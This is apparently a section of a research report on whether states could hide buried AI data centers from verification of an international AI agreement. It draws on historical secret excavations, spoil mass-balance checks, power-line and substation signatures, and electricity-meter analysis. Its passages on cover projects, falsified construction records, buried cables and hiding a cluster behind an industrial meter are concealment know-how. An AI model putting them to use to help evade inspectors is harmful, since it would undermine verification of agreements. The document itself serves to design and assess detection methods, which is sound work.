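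Satellite images have not shown what the tunnels are for. Iran announced a centrifuge assembly plant, but CSIS also considers enrichment or other weapons-related work possible. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute Israeli intelligence's claim that Iran moved centrifuges inside in late 2025. It saw only construction vehicles and no extra security, so it doubted that the site was ready for enrichment. In *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, Albright (2026) also judged in July that the site was not yet operating. Iran has never let IAEA inspectors in, according to DW.

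The depth is uncertain too. DW cites an estimate that parts of the facility lie 80 to 100 meters down. CSIS warns that spoil cannot establish depth, because a tunnel produces the same amount of rock whether it runs up, down or level. The height of the mountain above the entrances is better evidence, as it was at Punggye-ri, but an estimate based on it would be wrong if the tunnel slopes.

According to Albright and colleagues, Iran built another tunnel complex in the same mountain range in 2007, left it dormant for more than a decade and began reactivating it around 2020. By August 2025, workers were reinforcing its entrances with thick concrete and burying them in soil. Reusing the existing tunnels would produce much less spoil than digging new ones of the same size.

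### Lop Nur and the complex near Beijing

China tested nuclear weapons at Lop Nur, in its northwestern desert, from 1964 to 1996, some of them in tunnels. Because the site was already known, analysts only had to notice that digging had resumed. The US State Department's arms control compliance report of April 2020 mentioned "extensive excavation activities" there, and in July 2021 the American broadcaster NPR published commercial satellite images of what analysts believed was a new tunnel. In December 2023, the New York Times published images of a drilling rig that could bore a deep vertical shaft.

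A tunnel entrance and fresh spoil at a test site are good evidence of work on test tunnels, since the location makes most other explanations unlikely. They are weak evidence that China plans a nuclear explosion, because the tunnel could also be for experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction, or a precaution in case another country resumes testing.

Excavation at a military complex near Beijing is obvious in satellite images, but the location gives little indication of the site's purpose. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that China was building the complex on about 600 hectares some 30 kilometers southwest of the capital. Major construction had begun in mid-2024. Images showed deep pits, which military experts thought would hold hardened bunkers, and US intelligence believed the complex would be a wartime command center far larger than the Pentagon. China has not confirmed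 this. An analyst would also expect large pits and heavy concrete at a covered data center, and a modern command center would contain many computers anyway, so images of the excavation alone could not distinguish the two.

### How long detection took

| Site | Digging began | Officials noticed | Public learned | First public cue | Delay to officials | Delay to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
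| Kumchang-ri | By 1989, in one account | 1989, in the same account | August 1998 | Leaked intelligence | Unknown | 9 years or more, if that account is right |
| Natanz | 2001 | Not public | August 2002 | Opposition group | Unknown | 8 to 19 months |
| Fordow | As early as 2002 | 2006 | September 2009 | Government announcements | About 4 years | About 7 years |
| Pickaxe Mountain | August 2020 or soon after | 2020 | 2020 | Iran's announcement | 3 months at most | 3 months at most |
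| Lop Nur, recent tunnels | Probably by 2019 | By April 2020 | April 2020 | US government report | Unknown | Unknown |
| Complex near Beijing | Mid-2024 | By January 2025 | January 2025 | Newspaper report with images | 7 months at most | About 7 months |

The delays range from a few weeks to nine years, so an average of the six delays would mean little. Some of the dates are also uncertain. If Fordow's delay is measured from the renewed construction of 2006 or 2007, the public delay falls from about seven years to two or three, and the official delay to almost nothing. The earlier date is more relevant to a hidden data center, because the builder would aim to finish digging the halls before anyone noticed.

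The public first learned of five of the six projects from a government, an exile group or a leak. The builder announced the Pickaxe Mountain project, and the leaked intelligence about Kumchang-ri came largely from satellites. Satellite images were central to the first public report only for the complex near Beijing. None of the six is a clear case of an outside analyst finding a secret excavation by searching a whole country.

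A tip is valuable because it shrinks the area to search. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometers, but if a source can place a site within 20 kilometers, the search area falls to less than 1,300 square kilometers, under a thousandth of the country. The pit at Natanz was large enough to appear in the medium-resolution images that civilian satellites were taking in 2001, but nobody outside Iran had a reason to examine that patch of desert.

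More recently, several Asian officials told the Institute for Science and International Security that North Korea had a second site for testing the explosives used in nuclear weapons, somewhere around Kumchang-ri. The institute searched Google Earth and found a likely candidate one kilometer from the empty tunnels, according to *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026). The site was already visible in an image from 2010. Another group had noticed it earlier and labeled it a missile launch site, so spotting it had not settled its purpose.

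### How the sites compare in size with a data center

Rough sizes are available for three of the nuclear sites. FAS gives Kumchang-ri a volume of 400,000 m³, without identifying who estimated it. If that is the in-place volume, it is about two-thirds of the volume in the 150 MW case and would hold a 103 MW cluster under the working values. If it is the spoil volume, the site would hold 68 MW. Either way, the tunnels' layout could greatly reduce that capacity, as it ruled out a reactor.

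The three underground structures at Natanz have a combined footprint of 62,000 to 72,000 m², depending on which measurements of the halls are right. At 300 m² per megawatt, that is enough for about 200 to 240 MW. Brannan and Albright put the pit's depth at almost 25 meters, which means at least 1.5 million m³ of soil and rock, and an estimate from that volume would be much higher, at about 400 MW under the working values. But the roofs are 8 meters below the surface, so nearly a third of the pit's depth only made room for cover. Floor area is therefore the better basis for an estimate when the floor is visible.

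Fordow is closest in size to the smallest reference case, a 10 MW cluster. Fox News describes a plant for 3,000 centrifuges. At the one square meter per machine that Albright and Hinderstein used for Natanz, they would need about 3,000 m², the same floor area as the cluster. This leaves out workshops and corridors, so the complex is probably larger. Still, according to the best public account, a space of roughly this size went unnoticed for about four years, even though several intelligence agencies were watching Iran closely. It stayed out of the news for seven years.

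The Iranian plants also resemble data centers in leaving few chemical traces. Centrifuge plants are the hardest nuclear facilities to detect by sampling the air over a wide area, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021). A data center has no uranium to leak, but it uses much more electricity than a centrifuge plant of the same floor area and gives off correspondingly more heat.

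The complex near Beijing covers about 20 times the 30 hectares of floor space in the 1,000 MW case, but most of the complex is probably roads, yards and surface buildings. Without measurements of the pits, its size is weak evidence of how much space will be underground. Public estimates for Pickaxe Mountain and the new Lop Nur tunnels focus on depth and activity, and do not include a reliable volume.

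### The sites that are missing

A table of discovered sites cannot give a detection rate, because the number of undiscovered sites is unknown. The table would look the same whether these six were the only large secret digs of the period, in which case outsiders found all of them, or there were 60, in which case outsiders found a tenth.

The table is also biased toward short delays, particularly for recent projects. A site begun in 2020 can appear in it today only if it became public in less than seven years. If a site begun that year stayed secret for as long as Fordow did, it would not become public until 2027. The quick discoveries at Pickaxe Mountain and near Beijing therefore do not prove that detection has become faster.

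In 1998, outsiders who doubted the story about Kumchang-ri could not buy a sharp image of the site. The first commercial satellite with a resolution of one meter went up in 1999, according to the German Federal Foreign Office, and constellations of small satellites now photograph the whole planet every day. These changes shorten the time between the first digging and the first image of it, but they do less to shorten the time before a person or a program examines the image and recognizes what it shows.

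The second gap is between what governments know and what they disclose. According to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, governments found Fordow three years before they announced it and would have kept quiet longer if Iran had not learned that they knew about it, though they planned to reveal it early in any talks. A US diplomatic cable from that time, published by Scoop, mentions "many suspect sites" in Iran that the United States was monitoring. In a more extreme example, declassified CIA images show excavation at Punggye-ri in 1985 or 1986, according to CSIS, about 20 years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

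The public delays therefore probably understate how well a major intelligence service can detect underground projects. But officials' accounts also need some caution. Panetta spoke after the discovery, when the CIA had an interest in appearing to have known early. Noticing an anti-aircraft battery in 2006 also did not establish that there was an enrichment plant behind it. For an agreement on AI, the date that matters is when a government becomes confident enough to accuse another, and at Fordow that took roughly three more years.

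The third problem is that these sites are in places that already drew attention. North Korea, Iran and China have been among the main targets of American intelligence for decades. Pickaxe Mountain is beside Iran's best-known nuclear plant, Lop Nur is China's only nuclear test site, and the new military complex is on the edge of the capital. A cavern far from any known facility, in a country that nobody suspects, would get much less attention. An ally of the countries doing the watching might have many more such places than a country under suspicion.

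Close attention also produces false alarms. The North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to The Speaker* (1999), by nine members of the US Congress, cites an estimate of 8,000 underground structures in North Korea. If ten of them were nuclear sites, a structure picked at random would have a 1 in 800 chance of being one. To raise that to even odds, an analyst would need a signature about 800 times as common at nuclear sites as at the others. Spoil and a guarded entrance fall far short of that, since most military tunnels have both. Size helps more, because few of the 8,000 can be as large as Kumchang-ri, but Kumchang-ri itself was empty.

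The same arithmetic would apply to a search for buried data centers in any country that digs a lot of tunnels. Analysts could use excavation to list places worth checking, then look for evidence that is much rarer at ordinary tunnels than at data centers. At Kumchang-ri, three days of inspection underground resolved more questions than nine months of argument over images and other intelligence.

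## Civil and industrial projects as cover for secret digging

A builder who cannot hide the spoil, machines and trucks of a large excavation can pass them off as part of a road tunnel or mine, which needs much the same equipment and also has to dispose of rock. If crews dig a computer hall off the tunnel or mine, the extra rock leaves through the same portal on the same trucks, and a satellite image shows only slightly more activity at a known project. The analyst then has to work out how much rock the declared project should produce and whether the site has produced more.

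### The bunker under the Greenbrier

In late 1958 the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia about four hours' drive from Washington, broke ground on a new wing. Underneath it, the US government built a bunker to shelter all of Congress from a nuclear attack. Staff and guests heard that the hole was for a conference facility, according to KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011). This was partly true, since one of the bunker's rooms served as an exhibition hall, and thousands of people walked through it without realizing they were in a bunker.

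The bunker has 112,000 square feet (10,400 m²) of floor on two levels, according to HistoryNet, so its footprint is about 5,200 m², enough for 17 MW under the working values. Construction took two and a half years and 50,000 tons of concrete, and the roof is 20 feet below ground, FAS reports. (Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* puts the bunker 720 feet down, which can't be right for an open pit.)

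Neighbors of the Greenbrier hotel noticed the digging within weeks. The hole was far too big for a hotel wing. Trucks brought concrete every day and also delivered huge steel doors and 110 urinals. Crews used the soil to extend the local airport, a few miles away. The hotel's historian, who arrived in 1978, wondered why a three-story building had taken three years to build. But the hotel was by far the largest employer in the area, and people there did not discuss the bunker with outsiders. Most of them also mistakenly thought it was for the president rather than Congress.

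An anonymous source ended the secret with a tip that brought Ted Gup, a Washington Post reporter, to the hotel in early 1992. The historian believes that the source worked for the federal government and objected to the cost of keeping the bunker running after the Cold War. The Washington Times published the story first, on Friday, May 29, and officials acknowledged the bunker the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*. The bunker had stayed out of the news for more than 33 years.

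### The soil from the Berlin tunnel

The CIA and British intelligence dug a tunnel from West Berlin into the Soviet sector to tap underground telephone cables. The tunnel was 450 meters long and 1.8 meters wide, and crews dug it between August 1954 and February 1955, according to *Engineering the Berlin Tunnel* (2004), an account by a CIA engineer who helped design it. The cover was a US Air Force radar site whose main building was a warehouse.

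The planners decided that none of the 3,100 tons of soil from the tunnel could leave the site. After weeks of debate, they gave the warehouse a basement to hold it, according to CIA's *Berlin Tunnel*. About an eighth of the soil stayed in the tunnel, where crews packed it into sandbags and stacked them along the sides. Crews presumably hauled away the soil dug for the basement openly, as they would at any building site.

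This method works poorly at the scale of a data center. The Berlin soil weighed less than 3% as much as the rock from the 10 MW case. A basement 5 meters deep would need a floor of 11,700 m² to hold the 58,500 m³ of spoil from that case, and digging the basement would remove more ground than digging the cavern.

Even this small project had odd details that people nearby could notice. Time magazine reported in 1956 that a civilian engineer had quit in disgust over the blueprints, asking why anyone would build a cellar big enough for a dump truck. The Army's Chief of Engineers had to settle the dispute by calling the building an experiment. Some soldiers recognized friends they knew to be engineers wearing Signal Corps insignia. The amplifiers in the tunnel warmed the ground so much that their operators feared a frost-free patch would appear on the road above, so they installed chilled-water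 cooling before winter.

A Soviet mole in British intelligence, not any of these clues, gave the tunnel away before the work began (Aftergood, 2007, *Clandestine Services History*). The Soviets left the wiretap running for almost a year, presumably to protect the mole, until East German telephone workers dug up the tunnel in April 1956.

### Project 816

Both of those excavations were small. China's Project 816, an underground plant for making plutonium, was two and a half times the size of the 150 MW case, but its builders relied on remoteness and discipline and, as far as is known, had no civilian cover project.

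In February 1967, China began building an underground nuclear facility inside a mountain near Fuling, in the country's southwest. Work stopped for good in 1984, with about 85% of the civil engineering done. Workers removed 1.51 million m³ of rock and dug 21 kilometers of tunnels, according to Chongqing television reports translated in Open Source Center's *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010). International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* gives the floor area as 104,000 m². Under the working values, the volume would be enough for 387 MW and the floor area for 347 MW, although the floor figure probably counts several levels. The rock was extremely hard, and if the 20,000 army engineers dug all of it in the eight years the broadcast mentions, they averaged about 16,000 m³ a month, no faster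 than the crews at Cheyenne Mountain.

Thick fog often covers the area, which helped conceal the work from satellites. But a 150-meter chimney still stands on top of the mountain, and if the builders put it up before 1984, it would have looked strange on an empty summit.

The Chinese government itself made the plant public. It declassified the plant in 2002 or 2003 (accounts differ, according to FAS's *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction*) and opened part of it to tourists in April 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Project 816* (2010) treats that opening as the plant's first public appearance and notes that outsiders had known of only two Chinese plutonium complexes. Zheng's *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing's Mountains* (2022) quotes a local driver who had known nothing about the plant until 2002. Foreign intelligence services may have found the site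 earlier without announcing it.

### How much ordinary digging there is

Norway publishes unusually good figures on tunnelling. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society's annual count, *Tunnelstatistikken 2025* (2025), reports that contractors removed nearly 6.4 million m³ of solid rock from tunnels and caverns in 2025, excluding mines. The 10 MW case would equal 0.6% of that total, the 150 MW case 9% and the 1,000 MW case 61%.

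Tunnels and Tunnelling's *Tunnelling Activity* reports that roads accounted for about 4.6 million of the 6.8 million m³ dug in 2024. Hydropower once had the largest share but has accounted for little of the digging in recent years. In 2020, when the total was 4.3 million m³, railway and hydropower projects contributed about 0.7 million (Geo365, 2020).

The yearly totals also vary widely. They rose by 841,000 m³ in 2024, according to NFF's *The Tunnel Statistics 2024* (2024), and fell by 460,000 m³ in 2025. Cavern digging alone grew by 1.1 million m³ in 2025, almost twice the volume of the 150 MW case. A secret cavern of that size would not stand out in the national figures even if the contractor reported its rock under another name. It would be harder to hide within one company's work, because Norway had 23 tunnel contractors in 2025 and the 150 MW case would have kept an average one busy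 for about two years.

China digs far more, but the available figures are for length rather than volume. It opened 910.8 km of urban rail lines in 2025, according to the China Association of Metros' *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), and 3,109 km of other railways, according to China's State Council. If 600 km of the urban lines run in pairs of tunnels, each 6.5 meters wide, they would have produced about 40 million m³ of rock and soil, not counting stations. If a tenth of the other railways run in tunnels with a cross-section of 150 m², they would have produced about 47 million m³. Spoil from the 150 MW case would equal 0.7% of the combined total, and spoil from the 1,000 MW case 4.5%. These percentages show only the order of magnitude, because the proportions of line in tunnel are guesses and crews dug these lines over several years.

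Mines and quarries move even more rock. American quarries produced crushed stone from roughly 550 million m³ of solid rock in 2025, and the Peñasquito gold mine dug more from its pit in four weeks than the whole 1,000 MW case would require.

National totals matter less than the size of the project next to the secret cavern, because an analyst examines one site at a time. The table gives the rock from each reference case as a share of the rock from a declared project:

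| Declared project | In-place volume | 10 MW | 150 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road tunnel, 5 km long, 70 m² section, 10% overbreak | 385,000 m³ | 10% | 152% | 1,013% |
| Metro line, 20 km of paired tunnels, no stations | 1.3 million m³ | 3% | 45% | 300% |
| High-speed rail tunnel, 10 km long, 150 m² section | 1.5 million m³ | 3% | 39% | 260% |
| Stad Ship Tunnel, Norway | 3 million m³ | 1% | 20% | 130% |
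| Underground mine, 1 million tonnes a year for ten years | 3.7 million m³ | 1% | 16% | 105% |
| Snowy 2.0 hydropower scheme, from 7 million m³ of spoil | 4.7 million m³ | 1% | 13% | 84% |

The Stad tunnel will let ships avoid a dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast. It is only 1,700 meters long (AF Gruppen, *Building the world's first ship tunnel*, 2026), but so wide and high that crews will have to remove about 3 million m³ of rock (*Norway greenlights first full-scale ship tunnel*). The table uses this figure on the assumption that it is the solid volume.

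### The mass balance check

A mass balance compares the rock that a declared project should produce with the rock at the site. For the road tunnel in the table, the expected spoil is

5,000 m × 70 m² × 1.10 × 1.5 = 577,500 m³

where 1.10 allows for overbreak and 1.5 is the swell factor. If the in-place volume and the swell factor are each uncertain by 7%, the expected spoil is uncertain by about 10%, or 58,000 m³.

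Now suppose the builder also digs the 10 MW cavern behind the same portal. The heap grows by 58,500 m³ to 636,000 m³. A measurement error of 10%, which is realistic for a well-surveyed pile, would be about 64,000 m³. The combined error on the difference is √(58,000² + 64,000²), or about 86,000 m³. The excess is smaller than that, and about a quarter of honest projects would show an excess at least as large by chance.

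A reasonable rule is to ask for an explanation only if the excess is more than twice the combined error. About 2% of honest projects would still fail the test. With errors of 10% on both sides, the smallest hidden share x satisfies

x = 2 × √(0.1² + 0.1² × (1 + x)²)

which gives x = 1/3. The secret excavation therefore has to be a third as large as the declared one before it reaches the limit, and even then it has only an even chance of being flagged. For this road tunnel, the limit is about 128,000 m³ of solid rock, or 33 MW.

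Every project in the table could therefore hide the spoil from a 10 MW cluster. Spoil from a 150 MW cluster would be obvious at the road tunnel and would probably be noticeable at the metro line or the rail tunnel, although stations might double the metro's volume and bring the share below a third. The ship tunnel, the mine and the hydropower scheme could each hide that much. Hiding the spoil from a 1,000 MW cluster would require a declared project of about 12 million m³, which rules out nearly everything except a very large mine.

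Better measurements would let the check catch smaller hidden volumes. If both errors fell to 5%, it would catch a hidden volume of 15%, or 15 MW at the road tunnel. At 3% it would catch 9%, just enough to detect the 10 MW case. Satellites alone are unlikely to reach this accuracy, but an inspector on site could scan the finished tunnel with a laser and weigh the trucks, since the spoil's weight does not depend on the swell factor.

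The inspector also has to verify the allowances in the calculation. Raising the declared overbreak from 10% to 20% would account for another 35,000 m³ of solid rock, almost all the rock from the 10 MW cavern. The inspector must also count rock that leaves the site. If the project used 22% of its spoil in concrete, as at the Gotthard, and the inspector left that out, the heap would be 127,000 m³ smaller than expected, enough to offset the spoil from two 10 MW caverns.

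Repeating the check during construction is more effective than doing it once at the end. When the declared tunnel is finished, or its crews stop for a few months, the heap should stop growing. The analyst can then compare the heap with its earlier shape, and 58,500 m³ of new rock would be easy to see unless the builder had timed the secret digging to match the declared work.

### Other mismatches to test

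An inspector can also check whether the rest of the site fits its stated purpose:

| Mismatch | What to compare | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digging continues after completion | Spoil and blasting before and after the announced date | Drainage, repairs or a late design change |
| A portal or shaft has no stated use | Its position and size with the approved drawings | Emergency exit or ventilation |
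| Security is unusually heavy | Fences and guards at similar projects | Explosives, theft or protests |
| Concrete, steel or equipment exceeds the design | Deliveries with the published quantities | Weak rock that needs more support |
| The power supply exceeds the project's needs | Installed capacity with the planned lights, fans and pumps | A boring machine or later expansion |

A civil or industrial project is most useful to a hidden data center as cover for its power demand. A 5 km road tunnel needs a few megawatts at most, so an extra 10 MW would be hard to justify once construction ends. A metro line or a large mine may already use tens of megawatts, so the same extra load would be much less conspicuous there.

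Deliveries can cast doubt on the official description of a project, as they did with a dig near the West Wing of the White House that began around 2010. The government agency in charge called it a standard upgrade of air-conditioning and electrical systems. OPB's *Trump's ballroom fight sheds new light on an underground White House bunker* (2026) reports that journalists saw a sprawling multistory structure going up underground and many truckloads of concrete and steel beams arriving. The builders had fenced off the hole, but the trucks still had to drive past the press. The materials were good evidence that the official description was incomplete, but weaker evidence of the structure's purpose.

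### Falsified records

A government willing to hide a cavern would also falsify the drawings and quantities that the inspector uses. If the drawings overstate the tunnel's length by a few hundred meters, the extra declared volume can account for the rock dug from the cavern. An inspector who can walk the tunnel can catch the false length, but many records describe work that is no longer visible, such as how much rock left by train two years earlier.

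But the builder does not write all of the records. The explosives supplier knows how much it delivered, the haulage company knows how many loads it billed for, and the workers know where they spent their shifts. Adding the 10 MW cavern to the road tunnel would raise use of explosives, fuel and rock bolts by about 10% each. One such figure proves little, since ordinary projects vary by at least that much. But averaging four independent records with errors of 10% each reduces the error to 5%, and a forger would have to change all four by matching amounts.

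*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work among six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

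The historical cases support both parts of that judgment. People exposed the Greenbrier and the Berlin tunnel, but only a government decision made Project 816 public, even though more than 60,000 people had worked on it. A state that uses army engineers and its own explosives factories has few independent suppliers, so the reply to the objection is weakest in the countries where inspectors would need it most. Tips can also come too late. The one about the Greenbrier came 30 years after the bunker was finished, while a secret cluster could complete a training run within months of being switched on.

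## Power lines, substations, water supply and access roads

A buried cluster needs electricity, cooling and a road for as long as it runs, so some of the infrastructure that serves it remains after the excavated rock has been hauled away. Electricity is the hardest of these to hide, because a large cluster uses as much as a town.

### How much power, at what voltage

The power connection has to supply pumps, cooling and conversion losses as well as the computers. The table below gives total power as a range, from 1.15 times IT power (Lefdal's guaranteed limit) to 1.4 times (Epoch AI's figure for most operators outside the big cloud companies).

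The power that a line can carry is roughly

P = √3 × V × I

where V is the voltage and I the current in each of the three wires that make up a circuit. Engineers limit the current because hot wires stretch and sag toward the ground. With typical currents of 400, 800 and 2,000 amperes, one circuit carries about 23 MW at 33 kilovolts (kV), 183 MW at 132 kV and 1,450 MW at 420 kV.

| IT power | Total power | Suitable voltage | Circuits, with one spare | Indoor substation |
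|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 11.5 to 14 MW | 33 kV | 2 | 0.04 ha |
| 150 MW | 173 to 210 MW | 132 kV | 2 or 3 | 0.6 ha |
| 1,000 MW | 1,150 to 1,400 MW | 420 kV | 2 | 4 ha |

The substation areas are scaled in proportion from a real project, a substation of about 0.8 hectares near Narvik for an AI data center that needs about 250 MW. Norway's energy regulator approved it in March 2026 (NVE, 2026). This scaling probably gives too little space for the smallest case and too much for the largest. The Narvik equipment is also compact because it is indoors and insulated with gas. An open-air yard of the same capacity could easily take several times as much land.

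Digging needs power too, but only a few megawatts for drills, fans and pumps. If a site with a modest construction supply gets a 132 kV connection just as the digging ends, whatever is going into the tunnels uses far more electricity than the digging did.

### Lines and substations from above

An overhead line appears in a satellite image as a row of evenly spaced towers, which are often easier to spot by their shadows. In a forest it also needs a cleared strip, roughly 30 meters wide for a 132 kV line and 40 meters or more for a 420 kV line. Ten kilometers of the narrower strip cover about 30 hectares, more than three times the area of the spoil heap in the 150 MW case. Crews have to keep the strip clear for as long as the line is in use. In a desert, the only signs of the line are the towers and a track for maintenance vehicles.

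An open-air substation is a flat gray lot with steel frames, box-shaped transformers and thin metal bars that carry the current. Analysts can recognize these parts at a resolution of 50 centimeters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A yard without transformers probably only redirects power. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, substations are often inside buildings, which hide these parts.

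The size of a substation gives a rough idea of its capacity. The local utility gave the capacity of one substation at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis as 150 MW. A second substation there looked about the same size, which suggested a similar capacity, and the utility's announcement of a further 150 MW for the site was consistent with this estimate. But these are neighboring substations on one utility's network, and the comparison would be less reliable in a country with different equipment.

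The CIA learned much more from power lines in the late 1950s, when it wanted to know how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. A plant's output was proportional to the electricity it used. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled Boston's power supply, started with a magazine photo of the control board for the Urals grid. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Reeves spent months matching the board to about 100 Soviet press references, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photos taken from the ground and from balloons. In one balloon photo, the width of the clearing through the trees suggested two 110 kV lines.

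In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk drew 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, over seven 110 kV and three 220 kV lines. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and a detailed study of the photos found the estimate about 10% too high. The plant used about as much power as the 1,000 MW reference case, but it was above ground and the CIA already knew where it was, so Reeves did not have to find it.

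American analysts also tried to use power lines to guide their searches. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* reports that plotting the lines visible in early satellite photos suggested several cloud-covered areas that deserved another look. In the cloud-free areas, analysts looked for new industries that could explain the region's large power supply and found none. Power lines can narrow a search, but a region may have spare capacity or customers that analysts fail to recognize.

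Krasnoyarsk-26, where the Soviet Union made plutonium inside a mountain, is a closer parallel to a buried data center. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) lists two 35 kV lines running to the underground area and steam pipes leading into its tunnels. At 400 amperes each, the two lines could carry about 48 MW. The main substation, fed from the Krasnoyarsk grid, probably also supplied the underground area, so an analyst who counted only the two lines could have underestimated how much power the area used.

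### Lefdal's transformers and buried cables

Lefdal put its new transformers, the most recognizable part of its power supply, inside the mountain. In April 2023 it announced a connection to the regional 132 kV network that raised its available power from 20 to 80 MW, according to Capacity (2023). The 30 MW transformers are in separate halls deep in the rock, and the company drilled passages for the cables. Mats Andersson, then marketing chief, said the main reason for putting them there was to keep out people and drones, Datacenter Forum reports.

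This removes the open yard of transformers, and with it the easiest way to estimate the site's capacity from above, but the site still needs a connection to the 132 kV network. Backup power may stay outside too, since iGuRu describes containers for a diesel generator beside the entrance. The working value of 300 m² of cavern floor per megawatt already includes some room for transformers, so a builder who copied Lefdal might not have to dig more than the central estimate.

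The last stretch of the grid at Lefdal can now carry 200 MW, and halls are ready for more transformers, so the company can more than double its power supply without building another visible power line. An analyst could use the connection's capacity to estimate how much power the site might eventually use, but could greatly overestimate its current use.

A high-voltage line that ends at a mountainside could supply a hidden consumer or carry power from an underground hydropower station. Images do not show which way the power flows, but a hydropower station should have a reservoir above it and a water outlet below.

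The builder can also bury the line. The Narvik data center will get its power through two 420 kV cables, each about 1.6 km long, and NVE judged that their visual effect would be negligible after construction. NVE (2020) approved two longer cables that run 9.75 km in a shared trench to a data center at Lista. At Rjukan, where a data center is increasing demand, the approved grid plan removes 1.8 km of overhead line and adds buried cables, according to NVE. A cable can also run through rock. The Norwegian government's *Equinor Energy AS søknad om anleggskonsesjon og ekspropriasjonstillatelse* describes a connection planned for a gas plant, with a 3.2 km section in a tunnel.

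The builder of a large cluster could afford to do the same. The whole Narvik connection should cost about 614 million kroner (roughly $60 million at ten kroner to the dollar), which is about 1% of the cost of the 150 MW cluster.

Burying a cable leaves a strip of disturbed soil that may be visible for a few growing seasons. The cable also has to join the existing grid, so that connection can be easier to find. The Narvik project, for example, needs two new sets of switches at an existing substation. If new high-voltage equipment appears at a known substation and no new overhead line leaves it, an analyst can look for a trench nearby.

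On the ground, common cable locators can detect the electromagnetic field of a live buried line, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's page *Underground Utilities*. In *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, written for the US Defense Department, Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) assessed ways to study buried military sites. They rated power-line monitoring as promising because it could reveal the machinery inside, but only with a sensor about 100 meters away. They thought overhead images could help find a buried site but would not readily reveal its function. A sensor on the supply cable could help identify that function, if someone could get close enough to place it.

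### Generating power at the site

A cluster with its own power plant needs fuel but not a grid connection. At Colossus, xAI installed gas turbines, which stand in rows with round exhaust stacks and large air filters. It had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photos showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

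The turbines that power a data center can be some distance from it. For Colossus 2, xAI put them across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI used turbine permits to help estimate the computing power of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. A secret power plant would have no public permit, but an analyst could still count its exhaust stacks.

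If the 150 MW cluster needs 180 MW in total and the turbines turn 38% of the gas's energy into electricity, they burn about 1.1 million m³ of gas a day, which requires a pipeline or a gas field on site. A buried pipeline leaves much the same strip of disturbed soil as a cable, but it also has valve stations and sometimes a compressor.

Diesel is practical only for a small cluster. With generators that are 40% efficient and tankers that hold 30 m³, the 10 MW case needs two or three deliveries a day, the 150 MW case about 36, and the 1,000 MW case about 240. Even two or three deliveries a day would stand out at a supposedly closed mine, though less so at a working one that already buys diesel for its trucks.

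Hydropower needs no fuel deliveries, and a data center in the same mountain as a hydropower station could take its electricity underground. No power line to the data center would be visible on the surface, but the station would send less electricity to the grid than its water flow should produce. An outsider would need good flow records to notice the shortfall, and even then a few megawatts might be hard to distinguish from the effects of repairs and dry spells.

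### Searching for hidden computing through the grid

Electricity meters can reveal clusters too small to find from their buildings or spoil. In November 2026 Parshall examined how well this might work in the United States, starting with groups of 16 H100s. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kW, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Parshall used a federal survey of commercial buildings, recorded meter readings, a national model of building loads and estimates for industrial sites.

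The method relies mainly on a customer's average load and its load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Most businesses have a load factor of around 0.5 because they close at night, while a training run has one close to 1 because it runs day and night. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. A cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out, and inspectors would have few false alarms to check.

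A more careful operator would put the cluster behind the meter of a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes that nobody notices the extra load if the factory uses at least five times as much power as the cluster. Only about fifty American industrial sites average 150 MW or more and could mask the 32 MW cluster of 20,000 H100s, so inspectors could visit them all. These sites are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters, chlorine plants and chip factories, and about half of them generate their own power.

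Splitting the cluster means it can be hidden in more places, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find part of it. Twelve groups of 2,048 chips would draw 3.3 MW each, and fewer than a thousand sites could mask one. If inspectors visited 77 of these sites at random each year for two years, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group, assuming they always recognize one when they visit it.

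The five-times rule is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on meters revealing the cluster at every smaller host. Parshall's own test of a very simple alarm, triggered by a 20% rise in monthly use lasting six months, missed 17 to 26% of such cases. Adding these missed sites to the pool roughly doubles the number of inspections. Better methods would probably miss fewer, but nobody has measured their error rates yet.

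There is evidence that utilities can find hidden loads of this kind. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, which helped it cut the theft by more than 80%.

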